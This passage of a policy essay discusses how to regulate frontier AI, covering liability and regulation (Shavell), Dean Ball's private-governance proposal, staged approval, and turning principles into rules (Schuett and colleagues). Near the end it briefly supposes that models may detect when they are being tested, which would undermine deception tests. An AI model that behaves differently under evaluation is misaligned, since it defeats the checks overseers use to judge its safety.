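Legislators can combine these approaches. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that regulation and liability generally work better together. A regulator knows too little about each firm's risk, so a single rule will be too weak for some firms. Firms facing only liability may be careless because they expect to escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. When the two are combined, the rule sets a minimum for everyone, and the threat of lawsuits gives unusually risky firms a reason to do more.

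Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead proposes that developers who accept oversight by a private body should gain protection from some lawsuits over their users' misuse of a model. They would remain liable for harm from their own use of the model and under statutes such as consumer protection law. In a weaker version, courts would presume in the developer's favour unless the claimant showed otherwise. The protection would encourage developers to join, but if the private body overlooked a danger, some victims would have no remedy. Shavell's reasoning suggests keeping the lawsuits as a second check.

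Governments could also introduce approval in stages. Carpenter argues that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, and that regulators learn by trying rules out. A legislature might, for example, require approval only for models that can help people design viruses, and extend the requirement if the regulator shows it can judge the tests.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend regulating frontier AI mainly through principles at first, and turning more of them into rules as knowledge improves. A principle might require that frontier AI be "safe and secure", while a rule would specify the tests for dangerous abilities that a developer must run. Compared with principles, rules make developers' duties clearer and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date more easily and can encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues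 also recommend supervising developers closely and urgently building up regulators' expertise.

This advice is based on several stated assumptions. Frontier risks are changing and poorly understood, and many safety practices are new. Developers are best placed to improve those practices and can cope with uncertain rules, but their incentives differ from the public interest. Regulators have limited expertise and information, but they are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

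The assumption about regulators' judgment is the most doubtful. An official can compare five developers and identify the weakest without knowing the ideal practice. But if all five have overlooked the same danger, the comparison will not reveal it, and an official who lacks the knowledge to write a rule may not notice that one is missing. Close supervision by outside specialists would help, which is why Schuett and colleagues want it from the start.

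Some principles could become rules sooner than others. Regulators could already specify who may copy a model's weights, but a compulsory test for deception would be premature if models can detect that they are being tested. Some principles might never become rules, because developers may prefer duties they can interpret themselves. American power companies kept their self-chosen methods for at least seven years after a survey exposed the problem. To guard against a similar delay, a legislature could set a deadline for the regulator to either write each rule or publish its reasons for waiting.
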